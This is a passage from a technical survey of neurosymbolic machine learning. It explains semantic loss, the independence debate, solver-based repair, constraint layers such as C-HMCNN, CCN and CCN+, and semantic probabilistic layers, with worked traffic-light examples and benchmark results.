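This is a weighted average of 1 − b and b, with weights a and 1 − a. Since 1 − b and b add up to 1, they cannot both be 1, so the average reaches 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, or the other way round. A network that gives both labels 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, even if the picture is so blurred that an even split is the right answer. To reach zero loss, it must be certain of one label without any evidence for the choice. To move from one solution to the other, training has to pass through scores with a higher loss, so an early wrong choice is hard to reverse.

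In 2024 van Krieken and colleagues proved more generally that independent scores reach zero semantic loss only if the labels with scores of exactly 0 or 1 are enough to satisfy the requirements, whatever values the other labels take. In the traffic-light example, at least two of the three labels must have scores of 0 or 1. If the network gives the traffic-light label a score of 1 but each colour 0.5, P is only 0.75.

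Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that missing negative examples cause the problem. They represented two lights by pictures of handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule "at most one light is on". When the training set included pairs that broke the rule, networks with independent scores learned to recognise each light. Without such pairs, they predicted "both off" for every pair, even when both lights were on. A network with a single softmax over all four combinations did worse than the independent ones. It recognised the pairs with both lights on, but favoured the same permitted combination for all other pairs.

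This is good evidence that independence can be harmless, but their networks had a different task, which was to judge whether an input obeyed a rule. A requirement here holds for every correct output, so no correctly labelled example can break it and there are no negative examples to add.

Their other argument is more relevant. Developers normally use the semantic loss alongside an ordinary loss on labelled data, which can correct the bias. Whether it does depends on the weight w. Suppose exactly one of Red and Green must hold, and the data contain many equally blurred pictures, half labelled red and half green. The ordinary loss, summed over both labels, is lowest when each score is 0.5. Once the semantic loss is added, the best scores are p and 1 − p, where p minimises

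*−ln(p(1 − p)) − w ln(p² + (1 − p)²).*

Up to w = 1, the minimum stays at 0.5. At w = 10, it moves to 0.95 for one colour and 0.05 for the other, although the evidence still favours neither. So labelled data protect against false certainty only when the penalty is small.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) continued the dispute with a task that has a reasoning shortcut, a way of satisfying every requirement while giving the symbols the wrong meaning. The networks saw two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and learned only whether the digits differed. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves that answer unchanged. All 20 networks with independent scores learned to give the right answer, but 11 of them confidently read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A model that predicts the second digit after the first avoided most of this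 false confidence, but only with a different loss that rewards an even spread over the possible answers. With the semantic loss, it was as overconfident as the independent networks.

Some ways of avoiding the independence assumption take fairly little computation. For "exactly one of two", the network can mix two sets of independent scores with equal weight, where one set gives all the probability to Red and the other gives it all to Green. With more labels, the number of sets needed can grow exponentially. Semantic probabilistic layers also avoid the assumption, and they remove the forbidden outputs altogether.

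Models that predict their outputs one after another, as language models do, need an approximation of the semantic loss because each probability depends on the earlier outputs. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) takes a sample from the model, builds a simpler distribution around it, and uses a circuit to compute the penalty on that distribution. This made outputs more accurate and more often admissible, but the penalty covers only outputs near the sample. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, produce the output over several steps, with scores that are independent within each step but dependent between steps. They report the best accuracy among comparable methods on tasks including path planning and rule-based driving.

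Fuzzy logic also partly avoids this problem. In the Łukasiewicz version, "not both" is fully true when the two scores add up to at most 1, so the network can give each label 0.5 without a penalty. Scores that meet this condition can't both exceed 0.5, so the output obeys the rule at that threshold. In 2024 van Krieken and colleagues suggested that this may explain why Łukasiewicz penalties often work better in practice, as they did for the most accurate model on ROAD-R. They also noted that the gradients of these penalties can vanish, in which case the penalties no longer guide training.

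By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes independence as a modelling choice that the field as a whole does not require, but accepts the critical results for models that assume independence, as the standard semantic loss does.

### When to use a penalty

The semantic loss helps most when a project has many inputs but few labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled pictures and the rest unlabelled, using the requirement that each picture has exactly one class. Accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. On a harder set of clothing pictures, it rose from 69.45% to 86.74%. With all the labels available, the gain disappeared on both sets. The push towards certainty that causes trouble with blurred traffic lights is useful here because every picture does belong to a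 single class.

With full labels, a penalty is worth trying mainly when the requirements are tight. Bortolotti and colleagues found that adding the semantic loss, with correct formulas, changed the average F1 by no more than 0.02 across their tasks, but raised it by 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku. A more expressive network may make the penalty unnecessary. Buleshnyi and colleagues trained a model that predicts each output from the ones before it, and it learned the constraints effectively from the data without being given them.

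A penalty also suits rules that are usually true but have exceptions, such as "pedestrians cross at crossings", since strong evidence in a picture can still outweigh the penalty. It can also be used with a constraint layer, improving the scores while the layer guarantees that the output satisfies the constraints.

Developers can tell that a penalty is failing when the violation rate on held-out data stops falling while still above zero, as it did at 30% for the paths. Increasing w may lower the rate further, but the network can also satisfy the rules by defaulting to a safe answer, like the networks that reported both lights off for every pair. Developers therefore have to measure accuracy as well as violations. They also need a separate test for inputs unlike the training data, such as night scenes for a network trained on daytime scenes, because the penalty was never applied to such inputs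 and the violation rate can be much higher on them.

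## Correcting yes-or-no labels after the network has scored them

Penalizing violations during training does not eliminate all of them, so a guarantee requires a step that also runs on new inputs after training. For yes-or-no labels, this step turns the base network's scores into an output that satisfies the requirements. A solver outside the network can search for the best such output, or a constraint layer can compute corrected scores with a fixed formula.

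### Exact repair with a solver

Exact repair assigns a penalty to flipping each label and searches for the admissible output with the lowest total penalty. Equal penalties produce the three-way tie described earlier in the traffic-light example, but penalties based on the scores can break it. A natural choice for a score p is the absolute log-odds, |ln(p/(1 − p))|. This is zero at 0.5 and grows as the score approaches 0 or 1, so flipping a more confident label carries a larger penalty. The penalty is 0.847 for Red (score 0.7) and 0.405 each for Green (0.6) and TrafficLight (0.4).

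| Admissible output | Labels to flip | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| Red with TrafficLight | Green, TrafficLight | 0.81 |
| Green with TrafficLight | Red, TrafficLight | 1.25 |
| no label | Red, Green | 1.25 |
| TrafficLight only | all three | 1.66 |

The repaired output is a red light. If the labels are independent, as the semantic loss assumes, the repair with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable admissible output, because flipping a label divides the output's probability by e raised to that label's penalty. The raw prediction has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252. Dividing this by e^0.81 gives 0.112, the same value as for Red with TrafficLight in the semantic loss calculation.

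A weighted MaxSAT solver finds the correction with the lowest total penalty. It takes the requirements as hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and the raw prediction as soft clauses ("Red", "Green", "not TrafficLight"), each weighted by the penalty for changing that label. It then minimises the total weight of the soft clauses it breaks. Because the guarantee comes from the hard clauses alone, badly chosen weights can reduce accuracy but can't produce an output that violates the requirements. Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver called RC2 with equal weights, which flips as few labels as possible. This choice reduced accuracy somewhat on ROAD-R.

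Exact repair requires running the solver again for every new input whose raw prediction breaks a requirement, which on ROAD-R means most inputs. The solver may also be slow in the worst case. Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues (2022) point out in *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge* that under some fuzzy logics, finding the nearest scores that make a formula fully true is equivalent to a form of MaxSAT and is therefore NP-complete. Modern solvers handle many practical rule sets easily, but a system with a fixed time limit, such as a car, needs a bound on how long the slowest case takes.

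The other drawback is that training can't use the solver's answer, because repaired labels, like rounded scores, have zero slope almost everywhere. The developer has to train the base network without the repair.

Daniele and colleagues avoid both problems with an algorithm that goes back and forth through the formula and adjusts the scores at each connective. It usually needs only a few passes, and training can use its gradients, but it may stop before the scores satisfy the requirements. A constraint layer can be fast, usable in training and guaranteed to satisfy the requirements, although it doesn't always find the smallest correction.

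### A layer for hierarchies

The simplest constraint layers handle hierarchies, in which every requirement has the form "if Red, then TrafficLight". Hierarchies are common in medical imaging, where a picture of the stomach is also a picture of the gastrointestinal system, and in the classification of texts and gene functions. When Red scores 0.7 and TrafficLight 0.4, a correction can lower Red to 0.4 or raise TrafficLight to 0.7. C-HMCNN, the 2020 layer, always raises the broader class. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, give its formula as

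*final score of A = max of h_B over all B in D_A,*

where h_B is the base network's score for class B, and D_A contains A and all its direct and indirect subclasses.

In the running example, TrafficLight rises to max(0.4, 0.7, 0.6) = 0.7. The guarantee holds because D_TrafficLight includes Red and all its subclasses, so the maximum for TrafficLight is at least as large as the maximum for Red. At any threshold, if Red applies, so does TrafficLight. However, the layer can't handle exclusions, and in the example it leaves Red at 0.7 and Green at 0.6.

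Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz used a small artificial task to show that the layer can also make learning easier. The inputs were points in a square containing two rectangles. The subclass was the points in the first rectangle, and the broader class was the points in either rectangle. The base network had a single hidden layer of four neurons, so it could learn only simple shapes.

When the first rectangle lay inside the second, the broader class was a rectangle, and the base network learned it directly. When the rectangles did not overlap, the base network learned only the second rectangle as the broader class, and the layer added the first using the subclass's score. When they partly overlapped, the layer used the subclass's score for 85% of the points in the first rectangle.

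The researchers compared this with two more rigid designs. One learned both classes separately and corrected the scores only after training. It did well when one rectangle lay inside the other, but not when they were apart. The other design learned the subclass and the rest of the broader class. It did well when the rectangles were apart, but not when one lay inside the other.

### Why the layer needs its own loss

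Adding the layer to a network and training with the ordinary loss can push scores in the wrong direction. Suppose a picture shows an amber light, so TrafficLight applies and Red does not. The base network gives Red 0.3 and TrafficLight 0.1, and the layer raises TrafficLight to 0.3. The ordinary loss on the final scores is

*−ln(0.3) − ln(1 − 0.3).*

The first term is for TrafficLight and the second for Red, but both values of 0.3 come from the base network's score for Red. The gradient is −1/0.3 + 1/0.7 = −1.9 for Red and zero for TrafficLight. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it would raise the score for Red, even though the image does not contain Red, and leave the score for TrafficLight unchanged.

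C-HMCNN's loss avoids this by letting a class take credit only from subclasses that are really present:

- if A applies to the example, the loss for A is −ln(max of h_B over those B in D_A that also apply)
- if A does not apply, the loss for A is −ln(1 − final score of A)

In the amber example, the maximum no longer includes Red, so the loss for TrafficLight is −ln(0.1). The gradients are now −10 for TrafficLight and +1.4 for Red, so training raises the TrafficLight score and lowers the Red score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that this loss never moves any class's score in the wrong direction.

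The fault in the ordinary loss gets worse in deep hierarchies. Suppose a class is absent but n of its superclasses are present, and they all take their final score h from it. The ordinary loss is then −ln(1 − h) − n ln h, which is lowest at h = n/(n + 1). With one superclass, training moves the absent class's score towards 0.5. With ten, it moves the score towards 0.91, so the network would learn to predict the absent class with confidence.

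Giunchiglia tested C-HMCNN on 20 public real-world datasets, measuring accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. A statistical test compared the methods' rankings across datasets. C-HMCNN outperformed the best existing methods for hierarchies. The tests used the layer and its loss together, so they aren't evidence for adding the layer to a network trained in the usual way.

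### Rules with several conditions

CCN, the 2021 successor, accepts rules with several conditions, some of which may contain "not". One example is that a medical image showing the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show the lower abdomen. CCN scores the condition "not B" as one minus B's score. Each rule then raises its conclusion to at least the smallest score among its conditions:

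*final score of A = max(h_A, smallest condition score of each rule that concludes A).*

Suppose every traffic light in a dataset shows either red or green. The developer can add the rule "if TrafficLight and not Red, then Green" to the two hierarchy rules. If the base network gives Red 0.2, Green 0.3 and TrafficLight 0.6, the condition "TrafficLight" scores 0.6 and "not Red" scores 0.8. The layer raises Green to the lower of the two, 0.6, and the output becomes a green light.

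The layer can use "not Red" only after Red's score is final, so CCN sorts the labels into groups and computes the final score of every label that follows a "not" in a rule before it applies that rule. CCN does not accept rule sets that make this order impossible. For example, "if not Red, then Green" and "if not Green, then Red" each need the other's result first. When the base network predicts neither label, adding either one would satisfy both rules, and the rules don't determine which to add.

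Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that, for the rule sets the layer accepts, its output keeps every label the base network predicted, satisfies all the rules, and adds only labels that the rules require. Only one output meets these conditions, and the time needed to find it grows in proportion to the number of rules. Daniele and colleagues therefore interpret this kind of layer as making a minimal correction under the minimum version of fuzzy logic.

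If "not B" is scored as one minus the score of B, the guarantee holds only at a threshold of 0.5, where B and "not B" always fall on opposite sides unless B scores exactly 0.5. Other thresholds require a different formula for "not". C-HMCNN doesn't have this limitation because hierarchies contain no negated conditions.

CCN also needs its own loss. Suppose the scores are the same as above, but the picture shows a red light. The layer wrongly raises Green to 0.6 by copying the score for TrafficLight. The ordinary loss would reduce Green by lowering TrafficLight, even though the picture contains a traffic light. CCN's loss instead raises both TrafficLight and Red, and the higher score for Red stops the rule from producing Green.

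In a three-class version of the rectangle experiment, a network that applied the rules only after training performed worse than one trained with the CCN layer and loss. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz report that CCN outperformed the best existing methods on 38 real-world datasets, some with hierarchies and others with more general rules.

CCN can only add labels, so it can't enforce exclusions, which make up most of the ROAD-R requirements.

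### A layer for any set of clauses

In 2024, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, in *CCN+*, extended the method to every requirement that can be written with "and", "or" and "not" over yes-or-no labels. The layer can now lower scores as well as raise them. As Buleshnyi and colleagues describe it, CCN+ has a compilation stage before training and a correction stage for each input:

1. The developer puts the labels in a fixed order.
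2. The compiler turns each clause into a rule whose conclusion is the clause's last label in that order.
3. Working backwards from the last label, the compiler eliminates one label at a time. It combines every rule that concludes "A" with every rule that concludes "not A", and adds the clause they imply to the rules for earlier labels.
4. For each input, the layer goes through the labels from first to last and adjusts each score to satisfy that label's rules.

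When the labels are ordered Red, Green, TrafficLight, the second step turns ¬Red ∨ ¬Green into "if Red, then not Green", and the other two clauses into "if Red, then TrafficLight" and "if Green, then TrafficLight". If TrafficLight came first, ¬Red ∨ TrafficLight would become "if not TrafficLight, then not Red", which has the same meaning but corrects Red instead of TrafficLight.

The adjustment in the fourth step can be written as an extension of CCN's formula. Rules that conclude "A" set a lower bound for its score, and rules that conclude "not A" set an upper bound:

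- *lower bound = the largest of the smallest condition scores, over the rules that conclude "A"*
- *upper bound = 1 − the largest of the smallest condition scores, over the rules that conclude "not A"*

The layer raises a score that is below its lower bound and lowers a score that is above its upper bound. In the running example, with Red first, the corrections are as follows:

- Red has no rules that end in it, so it stays at 0.7.
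- "If Red, then not Green" gives Green an upper bound of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so Green falls from 0.6 to 0.3.
- TrafficLight has lower bounds of 0.7 from Red and 0.3 from Green, so it rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

The final scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7, which at a threshold of 0.5 means a red light.

The third step adds nothing in this example, because Red and Green appear only with a "not" and TrafficLight only without one. It matters when rules conflict over a label. Suppose the order is Red, Pedestrian, TrafficLight, and the rules are "if Red, then TrafficLight" and "if Pedestrian, then not TrafficLight". If Red scores 0.9 and Pedestrian 0.8, TrafficLight would have to score at least 0.9 and at most 0.2.

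Eliminating TrafficLight from the two rules produces a new rule that they together imply, "if Red, then not Pedestrian". The layer applies this rule first and lowers Pedestrian to 0.1. The upper bound for TrafficLight is then 0.9, the same as its lower bound, so the two bounds no longer conflict.

### Why no step undoes an earlier one

Raising TrafficLight's score to satisfy one rule might break another, so a method that repaired rules in an arbitrary order could repeat the same corrections indefinitely. CCN+ avoids this by making corrections in a fixed order.

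Each rule for a label mentions only that label and earlier ones, and the layer never changes a label once it has set it. So when the layer satisfies a rule, every score in the rule is final, and no later step can break it. The layer enforces each original clause when it reaches the last label in that clause, so all the clauses hold once it has processed every label.

This could fail only if the conditions of two rules held at once, one requiring a label A and the other forbidding it. When the compiler eliminated A, it combined these rules and added a clause that prevents their conditions from all holding together. That clause involves only earlier labels, so the layer has already enforced it, and the conflict can't arise.

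The bounds may still cross when both are on the same side of 0.5, but then every score between them gives the same label. The proof doesn't cover scores of exactly 0.5, where A and "not A" are tied, so an implementation needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Elimination also exposes contradictory requirements, because the compiler then derives an empty clause, which no output can satisfy.

### The order of the labels is a modelling decision

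The guarantee holds for any order, but the output may differ. If the layer corrects TrafficLight first, that label's score stays at 0.4. The rule "If not TrafficLight, then not Red" then caps Red at 0.4, and the corresponding rule does the same for Green. All three scores end at 0.4, so the layer predicts no label. If it corrects Green first, it predicts a green light.

| First label | Red | Green | TrafficLight | Output | Price under exact repair |
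|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Red with TrafficLight | 0.81 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Green with TrafficLight | 1.25 |
| TrafficLight | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no label | 1.25 |

In this example, the order of the other two labels makes no difference. The first label keeps its raw score, and the layer adjusts the others to fit it. Only starting with Red gives the smallest total change, because the layer corrects one label at a time without minimizing the total. As with CCN, the guarantee holds only at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, the scores in the last row would yield all three labels.

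A car could crash if its network misses a red light or reports it as green, while reporting a green light as red usually only causes a delay. This is a reason to put Red early in the order, although that order would also label some green lights as red. Another reasonable approach is to start with the labels that the base network recognises most reliably, so that unreliable scores don't override reliable ones. Buleshnyi and colleagues start with the labels that appear in the most clauses. That rule doesn't determine an order in the traffic-light example, because every label appears in two clauses.

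Training probably reduces the effect of the order. If TrafficLight comes first, the layer can output a colour only when the TrafficLight score is high enough, so training strongly pushes the base network to score that label highly for pictures of coloured lights. But the developer must choose the order before compilation, and the layer uses the same order for every picture. Exact repair can keep the Red label in one picture and the TrafficLight label in another, depending on which was scored more confidently.

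### Compilation cost and results

Compilation can require a lot of computation. If ten rules conclude "A" and ten conclude "not A", eliminating A removes those 20 rules but can add up to 100 clauses. The new clauses can multiply again when the compiler eliminates the next label, so in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of labels. The elimination order also affects this growth, because it determines which rules are combined. Exclusions alone add no clauses, since two clauses that contain only negated labels cannot be combined. Most pairs of clauses in ROAD-R contain only negated labels.

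Once compiled, the layer uses only subtraction, minimum and maximum. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz show that, in CCN, a graphics processor can handle all the labels in a group at once using matrix operations, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of groups. A large compiled rule set still takes more memory and time for each input. CCN+ also needs a separate yes-or-no label for each value of a variable, which adds to the memory and time when variables have many values. Konathala and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to using CCN+ on large problems.

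Giunchiglia and colleagues tested CCN+ on 19 real-world datasets with logical requirements, including one for autonomous driving. As in the earlier versions, they adapted the loss to the layer so the base network could learn from the requirements during training. They report that CCN+ outperformed both the same kind of network without the layer and the best existing methods. However, in an independent test on artificial tasks by Buleshnyi and colleagues, exact repair improved accuracy more reliably than CCN+.

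## Giving forbidden label combinations zero probability

CCN+ corrects one label at a time, so its output depends on the order of the labels. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a final layer that needs no order because it works with whole combinations of labels. The layer assigns a probability to every combination, sets the probabilities of forbidden combinations to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

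### Removing and rescaling

For an input x and a combination of labels y, the layer computes

*p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ over all combinations y′ of q(y′ | x) × c(x, y′).*

Here q is the network's distribution before the requirements apply, and c is 1 for admissible combinations and 0 for all others. Z is therefore the total probability of admissible combinations under q. Because c can depend on x, the requirements can involve the input.

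If q treats the labels as independent, the traffic-light scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 give the same four products as in the semantic loss, which sum to Z = 0.304.

| Output | Before (q) | After (p) |
|---|---|---|
| no label | 0.072 | 0.237 |
| TrafficLight only | 0.048 | 0.158 |
| Red with TrafficLight | 0.112 | 0.368 |
| Green with TrafficLight | 0.072 | 0.237 |
| the four forbidden outputs together | 0.696 | 0 |

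The most probable output is a red light, as with exact repair. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the admissible outputs, so with independent scores the two methods agree unless there is a tie. Unlike exact repair, the layer lets the network train through it, and q can be more expressive than independent scores.

Training minimises −ln p for the correct output. If the picture shows a red light, this loss is −ln 0.368 = 1.00. It equals −ln q + ln Z, or 2.19 − 1.19, which is the ordinary loss *minus* the semantic loss. The previous kind of training adds the semantic loss instead. Because the layer discards the probability of forbidden outputs, making them less likely in the base network does not by itself lower the loss. A developer who removes the layer after training should therefore not expect the raw scores to obey the requirements.

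Rescaling also removes the false certainty that the semantic loss can cause. When exactly one of two labels must hold and both score 0.5, the layer gives each allowed output a probability of 0.5.

If a training example's labels break a requirement, the layer gives them probability zero and the loss is infinite. Some mislabelled boxes in ROAD-R broke a true rule, which the developers dropped. If they had kept the rule, they would have had to correct or remove those boxes before training with such a layer.

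### Two circuits that split the labels in the same way

On large problems, Z has too many terms to add up one at a time. Ahmed and colleagues compile the requirements into a circuit, as for the semantic loss, and use a second circuit for q. For each input, the network computes the label probabilities and the weights of the sums in the second circuit.

The layer needs the sum of the products q × c. It can compute this quickly if the two circuits combine into a single circuit of moderate size, which requires them to be compatible. Two circuits are compatible if, wherever both multiply parts that together cover the same labels, they split those labels into the same groups. Suppose both circuits separate TrafficLight (T) from the two colours (R and G). Their product can then be regrouped:

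*[a(T) × b(R, G)] × [a′(T) × b′(R, G)] = [a(T) × a′(T)] × [b(R, G) × b′(R, G)]*

The program can now compute one sum over TrafficLight and another over the colours, then multiply the two. If q had grouped Green with TrafficLight instead, the product would link all three labels, and the program would have to go through all eight combinations, a number that doubles with each added label.

Both circuits must also be decomposable, as before, and smooth, meaning that all branches of a sum cover the same labels. The traffic-light circuit for the semantic loss is not smooth. It omits TrafficLight from the branch where neither colour applies, because both values are allowed there. A smooth version adds the choice "TrafficLight or not TrafficLight" to that branch.

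Ahmed and colleagues prove that the size of the combined circuit is at most the product of the two circuits' sizes, and note that it is usually smaller. One pass through the combined circuit computes Z in time proportional to its size.

Finding the most probable output uses a similar pass, with each sum replaced by a maximum. In the example, the branch with neither colour gives 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, because "not TrafficLight" is the better choice there. The branch with one colour gives 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112, because Red's 0.28 is larger than Green's 0.18. The second branch has the larger result, and tracing its choices back gives Red with TrafficLight. This method is exact if both circuits are also deterministic.

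Another version uses only one circuit and puts the network's weights directly on the compiled requirements. The traffic-light circuit first branches on whether a colour applies. If one does, it branches on which colour, and if none does, it branches on whether there is a traffic light at all. No branch leads to a forbidden output. With a weight of 0.605 on "a colour applies" and then 0.609 on Red, a red light has probability 0.605 × 0.609 = 0.368, as before. Softmax makes the weights at each branching point add up to one, so this version doesn't need rescaling.

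### Capturing correlations

Independent scores are enough in the traffic-light example. The three scores can vary freely, and after rescaling they can produce any set of positive probabilities for the four admissible outputs. Most problems have far more admissible outputs than labels, so independent scores cannot produce every set of positive probabilities for them.

Suppose two traffic lights face the same road and nearly always show the same colour. One of them could be broken, so the developer does not write a requirement that they agree. In a blurred picture, the right probabilities might be 0.45 that both are red, 0.45 that neither is, and 0.05 for each of the two mixed cases. Independent scores can't express this. For any two scores a and b,

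*P(both) × P(neither) = ab(1 − a)(1 − b) = P(only left) × P(only right),*

but here the left side should be 0.2025 and the right side 0.0025. The layer doesn't help either, because all four outputs are admissible and it leaves their probabilities unchanged.

A circuit that mixes two sets of independent scores can represent a correlation between two lights. One set gives each light a score of 0.95 for red, the other gives each 0.05, and each set has a weight of one half. The probability that both are red is then (0.95² + 0.05²)/2 ≈ 0.45, and each case where only one is red has a probability of about 0.05.

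Such a mixture is compatible with every smooth and decomposable constraint circuit, because the program can regroup a product of single-label factors in any way. Ahmed and colleagues also describe building q from the same grouping of labels that the compiler used for the requirements. In the single-circuit version, they add copies of the circuit or of its sums, each with its own weights. None of these additions makes a forbidden output possible.

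The extra expressiveness makes the most probable output harder to find, because the parts of a mixture overlap and the mixture is therefore not deterministic. Suppose output A receives 0.3 from each of two parts, and output B receives 0.4 from the first part only. A is more probable, at 0.6, but a pass that takes the maximum over the parts instead of adding them compares 0.3 with 0.4 and picks B. Ahmed and colleagues accept this approximation. Any output the pass picks still has positive probability, so it is always admissible, even when it isn't the most probable.

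Models without a circuit structure can capture more correlations but lose the fast calculations. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network that reads the base network's scores and predicts the labels one after another, each depending on those before it. Computing this network's full distribution over n labels takes n × 2ⁿ evaluations, so the paper instead uses beam search, which keeps only the few most promising partial outputs at each step. Beam search guarantees neither a valid combination nor the most probable one, so the researchers had to add a separate mechanism to enforce the constraints.

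### What exactly the layer guarantees

Drawing an output at random from p and taking the most probable output are both safe, because each returns a combination with positive probability, and only admissible combinations have positive probability. The proof also holds only if Z is greater than zero. Sigmoid scores ensure this in exact arithmetic, since they lie strictly between 0 and 1. On a computer, a product of many small numbers can round to zero, so programs usually work with logarithms.

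Applying a threshold to each label separately can produce a forbidden combination, even though the layer gives that combination zero probability. For example, if exactly one of three labels must hold and all three are equally likely, each has a probability of one third. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects all three, which breaks the requirement.

Even when thresholding produces an admissible output, that output can also be a poor choice. After rescaling, the traffic-light labels have probabilities of 0.763 for TrafficLight, 0.368 for Red and 0.237 for Green. A threshold of 0.5 selects only TrafficLight, which is the least probable of the four admissible outputs, with a probability of 0.158.

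Whether thresholding can violate a clause depends on the clause's length. If a clause with two parts always holds, the probabilities of its parts add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Apart from exact ties, thresholding at 0.5 therefore satisfies every two-part clause, including all hierarchies and exclusions. In a clause with ten parts, such as the ROAD-R rule that every box has an agent, each part could have a probability of only 0.1, and thresholding at 0.5 would then violate the clause.

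A similar problem arises when a system reports a set of plausible values for each label instead of a single value. Sets built separately can break the rules, so Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) revise them jointly in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*.

### Tests on paths, rankings and hierarchies

Ahmed and colleagues first repeated the two tasks from the original semantic loss experiments: the shortest path on a 4-by-4 grid, with 1,600 examples, and the sushi rankings of 5,000 people. They then used 12-by-12 maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where the network receives a picture of the terrain and must mark the easiest route from one corner to the opposite corner. All methods used the same base network within each task. For the first two tasks, they also tested a variant of the semantic loss with a term for entropy,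 a measure of how evenly probability is spread.

| Task | Method | Single labels correct | Whole output correct | Output admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | ordinary loss | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Grid paths | semantic loss | 83.1% | 28.5% | 75.2% |
| Grid paths | semantic loss with entropy | 83.0% | 30.1% | 91.6% |
| Grid paths | probabilistic layer | 88.5% | 37.6% | 100% |
| Rankings | ordinary loss | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
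| Rankings | semantic loss | 72.4% | 15.0% | 69.8% |
| Rankings | semantic loss with entropy | 71.5% | 18.2% | 96.0% |
| Rankings | probabilistic layer | 72.4% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Warcraft | ordinary loss | 97.7% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Warcraft | semantic loss | 97.7% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Warcraft | probabilistic layer | 96.3% | 78.2% | 100% |

The layer got the most outputs entirely right on all three tasks, but its lead on the first two was modest. On test sets of 320 grids and 1,000 people, it got about 24 more paths and 26 more rankings right than the entropy variant, and the published results do not include the spread over repeated runs. Most of the layer's grid paths and rankings were still wrong, although all of them satisfied the constraints.

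The Warcraft result is much stronger. Almost every valid path the ordinary network drew was correct, so nearly all its failures were on the 43% of maps where it drew no valid path. The layer's gain of 23 percentage points equals solving more than half of those maps. The layer got slightly fewer individual labels right, because a wrong but valid route can differ from the correct one over a long stretch, while a broken path may miss only one step. Ahmed and colleagues report that the layer's wrong routes had nearly as low a total path weight as the best ones.

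To keep its size manageable, the Warcraft circuit allows only paths shorter than 29 steps, a limit taken from the training data. The layer enforces this limit as strictly as the real rules, so it cannot give the right answer on a map whose lowest-weight path has 29 or more steps.

The comparison with C-HMCNN used 12 datasets with hierarchies of 56 to 4,130 classes, and ten training runs on each. Both methods guarantee admissible outputs, so the test isolates accuracy. The layer got more outputs completely right on 11 datasets and about as many on the twelfth. Four of the datasets show the range:

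| Dataset | Whole output correct, C-HMCNN | Whole output correct, layer | Single labels correct, C-HMCNN | Single labels correct, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diatoms (microalgae) | 48.21% | 58.71% | 99.75% | 99.64% |
| ImCLEF07A (medical images) | 79.75% | 86.08% | 99.40% | 99.35% |
| Enron (texts) | 5.97% | 8.18% | 94.10% | 93.19% |
| Cellcycle (gene functions) | 3.05% | 3.79% | 98.26% | 97.84% |

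C-HMCNN got slightly more individual labels right than the probabilistic layer on 11 of the 12 datasets. One would expect this, because C-HMCNN learns each label separately while the layer learns whole combinations. A doctor who needs a complete and correct description of an image would prefer the layer, but C-HMCNN may be better for a search engine that looks up one label at a time.

More expressive circuits improved results on the validation data only up to a point, so the number of circuit copies needs tuning, like the size of the network. On the microalgae data, a version with two copies got 54.68% of outputs completely correct, while one with eight copies and a deeper network for the weights got 46.61%.

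### Later results on accuracy, speed and size

*To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) reports a comparison that is only partly independent, because Vergari also co-authored the original layer. The requirements came from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of what kinds of things exist and how they can be related, with rules such as "only artists can influence artists". The network had to classify two things and the relations between them on four artificial datasets, each with 1,000 training examples.

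| Method | Whole output correct | Output admissible |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 6% to 31% | 1% to 31% |
| semantic loss | 6% to 31% | 98% to 100% |
| probabilistic layer | 22% to 50% | 100% |

The semantic loss made nearly all outputs admissible but barely increased the number that were correct. The layer made outputs admissible and also made more of them correct. However, Lazzari and colleagues generated the examples from the same circuit they built into the layer, so the requirements fitted the data perfectly, which may not be true of real requirements.

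In a second experiment, the models received the labels of the two things and had to predict only the relations. A circuit can do this by fixing the known labels and finding the most probable values for the rest. All of the layer's outputs were still admissible. The semantic loss no longer clearly improved on the ordinary network, and on one dataset both produced admissible outputs about 77% of the time.

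Circuits used to run slowly on graphics processors because programs evaluated their nodes one by one. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts the nodes into levels and computes each level in parallel. For a circuit of 1.11 million nodes that encodes Warcraft paths, the time for a forward and backward pass over 128 examples fell from 18.9 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds. The circuit then took less time than the neural network, which took 2.8 milliseconds.

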